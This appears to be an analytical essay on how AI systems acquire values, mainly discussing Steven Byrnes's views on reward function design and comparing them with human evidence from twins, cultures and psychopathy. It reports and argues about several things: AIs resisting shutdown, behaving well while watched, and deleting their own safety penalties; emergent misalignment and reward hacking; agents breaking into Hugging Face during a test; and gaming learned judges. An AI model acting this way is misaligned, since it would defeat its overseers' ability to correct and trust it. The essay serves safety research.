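There is also evidence that the difference is partly inherited. In 2005, Essi Viding and her colleagues studied seven-year-old British twins and estimated the heritability of extreme callousness at about 0.67. In 2016, Luke Hyde and colleagues studied 561 adopted children and found that those whose biological mothers had a record of serious antisocial behaviour were more callous at age two, although the mothers had hardly any contact with them. The link was weaker if the adoptive mother often praised the child. An inherited tendency can therefore influence what a child comes to care about without determining it.

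Psychopathic people differ from others in more than their social motives. Psychopathic offenders are often slow to learn from punishment, and some psychologists think their main problem is that they fail to notice anything outside their current aim. Either could make someone callous even if their innate social rewards were normal, because they would learn less from those rewards. Many studies also take place in prisons, where histories of abuse, head injury and drug use are common. And since clinicians diagnose psychopathy partly from a lack of concern for others, we learn nothing from finding that psychopathic people lack concern. The finding that their general intelligence is intact is more useful.

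### The same genes in two countries

Twin studies leave out much of the influence of experience because they nearly always compare people within one country. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) raise this problem for happiness in *Worldwide Well-Being*, and it applies equally to values. Suppose that in each of two equally large countries, attitudes to authority have a variance of 1, half of it genetic. If culture alone puts the countries' averages 2 points apart, the variance across both countries combined is 2, and heritability falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

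Values often differ between cultures. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked people in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar to rank dozens of misdeeds. Hindu children there judged it one of the worst for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, while American children saw nothing wrong with it. Joseph Henrich and his colleagues later ran the same bargaining game in 15 small societies. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. On average, the Machiguenga of Peru offered 26%, while the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on sharing large catches, offered 58%.

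Populations that live far apart differ genetically as well as culturally, so changes within one country are better evidence. Byrnes cites same-sex marriage in the United States, though he exaggerates in saying that almost nobody there opposes it now. In Gallup's polls, support rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s, much too fast for genetic change to explain.

The division of Germany came closer to an experiment. Germans lived under two political systems for four decades, and there is little reason to expect genetic differences between East and West Germans. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that after reunification, East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for the unemployed, the sick and the old. The East's greater poverty explains some of this gap, but not most of it. By 2002, the gap had narrowed enough for them to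 predict that it would close within 20 to 40 years of reunification. They attributed about a third of the narrowing to older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest to East Germans changing their minds.

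## Predicting a machine's learned values from its architecture

A programmer can train a neural network twice with only one thing changed, which nobody can do with a country's history. This makes the sources of learned values easier to separate in machines than in people. The four sources are the architecture, the reward function, the training experience and chance. Chance includes the network's random initial weights, the order in which it meets its examples, and the actions it happens to try.

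How well we can predict learned values also depends on how much detail we want. Someone who knew how the human brain works could predict that most people will care what others think of them, but not that a particular person will want to be a good cellist.

Even the broad prediction depends on what counts as architecture. If the brain's architecture includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, we can use it to predict a good deal about what people will care about. If architecture means only the wiring plan, the learning rule and the hyperparameters, it leaves out the reward circuitry. A perfect account of how the cortex and striatum learn would not show whether a person will like sugar or company. In a machine, the learning algorithm and the reward function are usually separate pieces of code, so a programmer can change one without changing the other.

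### Same algorithm, different reward

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm, starting each time from random weights. After training, one network plays to trap a king and another plays to surround territory. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because changing the game also changes the experience.

Byrnes gives a clearer example: an AlphaZero that is rewarded for losing. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he applies it to the board game Othello, where a player that is superhuman at losing is in effect playing a different game. We can't tell from the architecture whether the player will try to win or lose.

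Knowing the reward function helps much more, but programmers sometimes know only what they meant to reward, not what their code rewards. Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible but is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because the code can penalize only detected lies.

*RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026) retells the story of a student who used simulated evolution, with winning as the reward, to produce a program that played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. The winning program played moves absurdly far away. Its opponent ran out of memory trying to represent the board and crashed, so the program won by default.

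### Same reward, different aim

Even a reward function that works as its programmer intended may not determine what aim a system learns. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over pits and monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging the obstacles skilfully. The reward was for reaching the coin, but the agents had learned to go right. Researchers call this **goal misgeneralisation**, in which a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but it uses them for an aim its designers did not intend.

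The rule that trained the berry network shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent learns how much a place is worth from two features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

worth = (w₁ × coin) + (w₂ × right-hand end)

In training, the coin is always at the far end of the level, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. If the coin's weight w₁ starts at 0.1 and the far end's weight w₂ at 0.5, the first estimate is 0.6 and the error is 0.4. Each correction adds the same amount to both weights until they reach 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1. The agent now predicts its reward perfectly in every training level. But in a level with the coin in the middle, it values the coin at 0.3 and the far end at 0.7, so it runs past the coin. If the starting weights were swapped, it would go for the coin. The architecture, reward and experience are the same in both cases, so the random starting weights determine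 which one the agent pursues.

Chance has a similar effect in real networks. In 2023, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of another of Langosco's tasks, a maze in which the goal had a particular colour and shape. They then offered each agent a choice between an object of the right colour and one of the right shape. Agents could differ in which they preferred even when their training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in a training run.

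Designers can reduce the uncertainty by varying the training experience. Langosco's team found that the agents ignored the coin much less often if it had been somewhere else in even a few per cent of the training levels. But the incentive to learn from rare cases is weak. If the coin is elsewhere in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs right still earns about 99% of the possible reward. In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that select the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods made agents more likely to learn the intended goal, though they did not always work. They also require a way to generate such levels, which is easier for a maze than for the real world.

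Byrnes describes a more worrying version in the same 2026 FAQ. Suppose a reward function includes a large penalty for injuring people, but the AI has never injured anyone. In most kinds of model-based reinforcement learning, a penalty that has never occurred doesn't affect the system's current goals. If the AI becomes able to edit its own code before it learns about the penalty, it might delete the penalty.

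### Does early training last?

Turner's earlier *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) questions whether a learner must end up wanting what its reward function rewards. It examines theorems showing that a reinforcement learner will eventually find the best policy for its reward function. A high reward in one situation gradually raises the values of the situations that lead to it, much as juice gave value to the tone that preceded it. This works only if the learner actually tries the rewarding situation. Turner argues that if the theorems applied to people without qualification, people's own learning algorithms could force them to become drug addicts. But a person can foresee what a drug would do and never take it.

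An agent's early aims might persist because they steer it away from experiences that would change them. If this is common, the values it ends up with could depend greatly on the first few weeks of training and on luck.

Byrnes expects early training to matter much less. A brain-like AGI would keep learning throughout its working life, as people do, with no separate training stage. Its programmers could choose what he calls its childhood environment, but not the real world it would later learn from. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he suggests mostly ignoring the childhood environment when predicting how such a system will behave after years in the world. He expects it to settle into whatever behavior suits its reward function there, as he thinks people do once they leave home.

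If Byrnes is right, copies of a machine with the same reward function but different childhoods should become more alike with age. If a machine can instead protect its early aims, some of the differences should last. The human evidence is mixed, since a shared upbringing has a lasting effect on religion and party loyalty but much less on many other traits. It is also an uncertain guide to machines that could copy or edit themselves, because they might preserve their aims much better than people do.

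### Same network, different further training

Large language models provide another way to hold the architecture constant. Developers pretrain them to predict human text, then usually train them further on smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) and with rewards.

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. But it also gave disturbing answers about a fifth of the time on a set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, for example saying that AI should enslave humans or recommending dangerous remedies for boredom. The original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

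In the control experiment's training examples, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the answers contained the same flawed code. Training on these examples did not have the broad effect. What the model learned from the code therefore depended on what the situation implied about whoever would write it. An engineer who looked only at the architecture and the code could not have told the two models apart.

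Other groups soon found that narrow training on bad medical advice can have the same broad effect. Researchers at OpenAI found that strengthening or weakening a pattern of internal activity that resembled a malicious character changed the model's misconduct. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also undid most of the damage. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model trained by reinforcement learning had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had also become more deceptive elsewhere. When told during training that such cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider effect largely disappeared.

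Pretraining also leaves tendencies that affect how a model behaves later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines whether training on text about dangerous AI helps make models dangerous, since the internet text used in pretraining includes fiction about hostile machines and technical papers on how AI systems cheat. It reports that adding more examples of well-behaved AI to this text improves the resulting model's behaviour. It also cites evidence that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining when developers train them further. Pretraining uses most of the data and computing power, so later corrections may be shallow.

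None of this means that the results are unpredictable. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes suggests that each kind of training signal produces its own kind of misconduct:

| Training signal | Typical misconduct | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Human vices such as spite and jealousy | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
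| Ratings from people | Flattery | A version of GPT-4o |
| Automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests | Ruthless literalness | The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Ratings from another language model | Trickery, especially on tasks too hard for the judge | Models that exaggerate their success on difficult work |

He puts emergent misalignment in the first row. In the third row's example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluator METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

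The table is an example of partial prediction. These models have broadly similar architectures, so architecture can't explain the differences between the rows. The training signal explains the general kind of misconduct but not the particular act. Byrnes admits that he isn't a heavy user of language models and relies on other people's reports. One reader pointed out that imitation explains why the Bing chatbot could be jealous and spiteful, but not why it was so much more jealous and spiteful than other models of its time, which had also learned from human text.

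### Aims that many rewards share

Some of an AI's goals may be predictable even if nobody knows its reward function. An AI that aims to earn money next year and one that aims to cure a disease next year will both benefit from staying in operation until then. More generally, many long-range goals are easier to achieve with more time, resources and information. AI safety researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the tendency of different final goals to lead to some of the same intermediate goals.

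A small calculation shows the idea. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. If someone switches the AI off, only one of them can happen, and if it stays on it can choose any of the other nine. Give each outcome a reward at random. The best of the ten is then among those nine with probability

9 ÷ 10 = 0.9

If 999 of 1,000 possible outcomes require the AI to stay on, the probability that a randomly chosen reward is highest for one of those 999 is 0.999. A capable planner would therefore avoid being switched off under nearly all randomly chosen rewards.

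The calculation's weak point is its assumption that reward functions are chosen randomly. Programmers choose them deliberately, and could try to write one of the rare ones that favour the off switch. The calculation also assumes that the AI cares only about the final outcome. A person who refuses to lie even when lying would work has a preference about how to act, and such preferences don't necessarily lead to gathering power.

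In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes accepts that instrumental convergence is not inevitable. It comes from preferences about the future, especially weeks or months ahead, because a plan to gain options takes time to work. He still opposes building AGI without such preferences, because he thinks it would achieve little and a less careful company would soon replace it with something more ambitious. He also rejects the claim that any powerful AI must care only about future outcomes, since people care about other things too, and human societies still invented science and built a world economy.

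If he is right about planning, the way programmers correct reinforcement learners today has a problem. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change something and try again. A good enough planner would expect this and prepare for it. It might behave well under observation while making itself hard to switch off, so the method would seem to work until it failed badly.

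Cooperation may also be predictable as a means to an AI's other goals. In a world of laws and markets, even an AI that cares about nobody will often do best by keeping its promises. Byrnes answers that people choose partners partly by whether their kindness is real, because a business partner who is honest only while it benefits them becomes a risk when circumstances change. He thinks AIs will eventually be numerous and capable enough not to need people, and that kindness that was only a means would then end.

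These forecasts concern the means an AI would use to reach its goals, not its learned values in the full sense. We can predict that an AI will probably resist being switched off without knowing what it wants to stay on for. Byrnes also considers the arguments that AI will be ruthless broadly right, but not conclusive.

### Three classes of drive

Byrnes divides the drives that someone might give an AGI into three classes.

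| Class | Possible examples | In people? | In future AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, and perhaps an urge to attend to people, language or technology | Yes | Yes |
| Human but optional | Sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness, awe, disgust, hunger | Usually | Only if someone works out how they operate and builds them in |
| New to the world | Increasing a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell, doing what a supervisor wants | No | Yes, by default |

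Byrnes thinks curiosity is necessary mainly at the start. A learner that knows nothing can't see why information would be useful, so something has to reward it for exploring. Later, an AI that wants a better solar cell will look for information anyway, because it has learned that information helps. Curiosity alone might lead a machine to endlessly look for deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, so Byrnes suspects an AGI will also need something to direct its attention, like the reflex that turns a newborn's eyes to faces.

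The first class is a partial exception to the rule that we cannot infer a learner's motives from its design. If nothing can become generally intelligent without curiosity, then we can infer that any AGI once had some. One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from how the cortex is organised rather than from the hypothalamus and brainstem. He replied that some circuit has to turn signals about the cortex's activity into reward. He conceded that when an important connection runs between the two regions, it is somewhat arbitrary which of them it belongs to. So whether curiosity is part of the architecture or the reward function is partly a matter of definition.

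Byrnes argues that social drives are optional for general intelligence, because some people lack some of these drives but are still intelligent. His main example is psychopathic people. Another is a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. He also cites people with autism or schizophrenia, who he thinks have unusual social drives but are still generally intelligent.

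This evidence supports the claim about individuals, but Byrnes usually measures general intelligence by what societies can do, such as inventing language and science from nothing. All his examples grew up in societies built mostly by people with ordinary social drives, who fed them, talked to them and taught them. It is less clear that a whole population without such drives could have invented language and science. He could answer that machines can cooperate by other means. In the 2026 FAQ, he suggests that AIs could inspect one another's code, sign sophisticated contracts, or work in groups of copies of one AI.

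He concludes from the three classes that brain-like AGI would by default have motives unlike any person's. Researchers want powerful systems, so they will copy the brain's learning algorithms and add the drives those algorithms need to work. They don't know how sympathy works in the brain and don't need it to make progress. For the other drives, they will write whatever reward seems to suit the job. Someone who wants an AI to make money will reward it when the bank balance rises. This will work well until the AI becomes competent enough to consider borrowing the money or hacking the bank's website.

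Much of this is a forecast about researchers, not algorithms, and it could be wrong for that reason. For example, a company that feared such an accident might delay its product until someone worked out a safer reward. It is harder to dispute the more technical claim that a learning algorithm won't add sympathy to a reward function that contains nothing to produce it.

### Can a map want anything?

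Jeff Hawkins starts from a similar picture of the brain but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he writes that the neocortex learns a model of the world that has no goals or values of its own. In Byrnes's paraphrase, the model is like a map on a table, which never does anything dangerous. Hawkins attributes greed and the urge to survive to older parts of the brain. He wants to copy the neocortex and leave those parts out, so he sees little reason to fear the result.

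Hawkins is right that a machine that only predicts its inputs would have no goals, for the same reason that a planner whose reward is always zero never acquires any. Byrnes objects that nobody plans to build only a predictor. A machine that does useful work needs some equivalent of the older parts of the brain, and Hawkins expects future machines to have one, but he says little about its design. Byrnes says the important question is whether the whole system is safe, and that depends on how this part is designed.

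Byrnes also finds a contradiction in Hawkins's book. Hawkins later describes "we", meaning the model in the neocortex, as trapped in a body largely controlled by an ignorant old brain, and hoping for a better future. A model with no goals could not hope for anything. I think Byrnes has the stronger argument. The map argument shows that a learner's aims must come from something other than its ability to model the world, but it doesn't establish what engineers will add.

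### What to put in the reward slot

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, proposed an AI design with a two-part cost module in his 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A hardwired part measures discomfort and can't learn, while a trainable critic predicts future discomfort. This is close to Byrnes's account of the brain, where the hardwired part corresponds to the steering subsystem and the critic to a Thought Assessor. Byrnes objects that LeCun says too little about what the hardwired part should measure. A fixed cost is more predictable than one that changes, but whether it makes the AI care about people depends on what it measures.

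David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton proposed something different in a 2025 essay on what they call the era of experience. They want agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* lists some of the signals they propose, such as resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and test results. Human opinion could count too, if the person had experienced the result, such as by tasting a cake the agent helped to make.

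A fixed signal would suit only one purpose, so they suggest letting the user guide the reward. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes's reply, quotes their example of a user who asks for help getting fitter. A neural network would turn this request into a reward based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

Byrnes recommends testing any such idea by adding the words "ruthlessly maximise". A helpful coach rewarded for more steps might suggest a walk, but an agent ruthlessly maximising the number of recorded steps could also fake the readings. He applies the same test to an AI that earns reward whenever a supervisor presses an "approve" button. The AI could get the supervisor to press it by being helpful or by kidnapping the supervisor's children.

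A neural network used to judge the AI's behaviour can also fail on unusual inputs. When researchers searched for the images that most strongly activated an image classifier's outputs, they got strange patterns rather than good pictures of the object. The classifier gave sensible answers for ordinary photographs, but the search produced images very unlike them. A capable agent would similarly search for behaviour that its learned judge rates highly, and Byrnes expects it to find something its designers never meant to reward. Silver and Sutton would let users correct the reward with further feedback. That could work for a fitness coach that people can switch off, but a more capable agent might find it easier to influence the feedback.

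The third option is to copy the circuits that sometimes make people kind. *Reward Function Design* (2025) treats human social instincts as proof that some reward functions produce learners that aren't always ruthless. Byrnes thinks this is because the reward depends partly on what a person is thinking, and not only on what they do or what others can see. Such a reward would help discourage lying even in private, because the penalty would follow the thought of betraying a friend. If the penalty came only from getting caught, the learner would learn to hide its lies.

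Copying the circuits is not possible yet, because nobody knows what they are. Byrnes's theory of sympathy depends on signals in the hypothalamus that no one has found. Evolution produced the human reward function by testing variations over huge numbers of lifetimes, and he points out that AI companies can't afford millions of full-size training runs. They could tune the strength of each drive automatically, but someone would have to write the drives first. Copying the circuits would also bring human faults, since in his theory the circuit that produces compassion can also produce spite.

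Byrnes therefore calls for a research field of *reward function design*. He says a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. Similarly, neuroscientists interested in AI are much more curious about how the cortex learns than about what the hypothalamus rewards. The new field would combine the study of human drives with AI researchers' existing ideas, such as inferring a person's aims from their behaviour. He gives this programme four stars out of five in his list of research priorities, and five for ideas aimed directly at making AI safe.

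Some people suggest giving the AI a good childhood instead, since it might return the kindness people showed it. But kindness works only on a learner that already has some reason to value it. Byrnes points out that some children of loving families grow up to be psychopaths, and that many Native American groups were generous to European colonists, who often did not return the kindness.

### Do human values come free with human text?

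Early chatbots are a strong objection to this way of thinking. Nobody wrote a reward function for sympathy into them, yet they were mostly polite, understood what people meant, and could discuss right and wrong. *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that discussions of AI risk before about 2022 assumed people could not convey their intentions or values to a computer. Language models have made that assumption false, so the old arguments need to be re-examined. The essay claims only that developers can now partly give a model human values, not that the problem is solved.

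Byrnes accepts much of this for the models of recent years. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he says it is implausible that these models were only acting nice while plotting. He attributes their niceness to pretraining, which he says turns observations directly into behaviour. If a person in the training text comforts a sad friend, the model becomes more likely to produce comforting words in that context, even if it had no prior wish to comfort anyone.

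Byrnes thinks brains have no such mechanism. Suppose you see Ahmed queuing for ice cream. You learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives you a reason to join the queue only if you already want ice cream. If someone you admire takes up skateboarding, you may want to try it, while if someone you despise takes it up, you may want to avoid it. Since the desire differs when the observation is the same, it must come from something else. In people, he says, it comes from social drives. A brain-like AGI without them could learn everything about human kindness from books and treat it only as information about how people behave.

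A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* suggested that children may absorb helpful behaviour from their culture without being rewarded for it, much as they absorb grammar. Byrnes answered that people in every culture know they could be mean or dishonest instead, so kindness is a choice that depends on what they want rather than an assumption they have never thought to question. This seems right about kindness but less convincing for small habits such as accents and gestures.

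To show how much language models owe to imitation, Byrnes imagines one that has to prove a difficult theorem. His figures, which he says are partly made up, give its chance of success after each stage of training. One way to measure a stage's contribution is in bits, by taking the logarithm of the improvement:

bits = log₂(new chance ÷ old chance)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
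|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% | 156 |
| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% | 3 |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 30% | 5 |

Predicting text supplies about 95% of the total in this invented example. Byrnes repeated the argument with different invented figures in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). He also noted that models still mostly reason in readable English. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so if it had reshaped the models completely, their reasoning should have drifted towards gibberish.

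But bits are a poor measure of influence on values. As one reader objected, it takes a lot of information to specify which pastry each Norwegian bakery is famous for, and none of it affects a model's goals, which might take up very little. In Byrnes's own Othello example, swapping the signs of the reward changes one bit and reverses the aim. Byrnes replied to the reader that pretraining affects goals too, since a model that completes "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has learned something like a goal from human text. That is true, but it doesn't show that whatever supplies 95% of the bits also supplies 95% of the values.

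He also expects the human influence to weaken. Pretraining gives a model a mixture of nice, nasty and incoherent behaviour, in which most of the niceness is genuine. Training on ratings selects nice behaviour, whether the niceness is real or faked. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks then selects whatever succeeds, honestly or not. He thinks that the more of this training a model gets, the more it dilutes the model's niceness. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that account, and so do reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more. The Anthropic experiment shows that the setting of the training can limit the damage, so using rewards doesn't inevitably dilute niceness.

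Byrnes goes further for brain-like AGI, arguing that it would have no human niceness to dilute, because it would choose all its actions through rewards and planning and never copy human behaviour automatically. This follows from his definition of brain-like AGI, but whether it matters depends on what engineers build. They might instead reach general intelligence by giving language models more and more reinforcement learning, in which case some human values learned from text could survive.

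Byrnes's reason for expecting a different kind of AI has become weaker during 2026. In January, he wrote that language models, unlike societies of people, can't really "figure things out" beyond what people already understand. In the July comments on his article about imitation, he said this would never change. By then, language models had produced new mathematical results, including one on the unit distance conjecture. Byrnes argued that mathematicians could follow such results using concepts they already had, whereas AlphaZero had gone past centuries of accumulated knowledge of chess and Go. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a strict limit on figuring things out. His other standard example, founding and running a company for years without help, is a different sort of test.

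If language models turn out to have no such limit, fewer people may need brain-like AGI. Its reward function will then matter less, and the dilution of human values in language models will matter more. Byrnes says he can't derive from first principles how fast this dilution happens.
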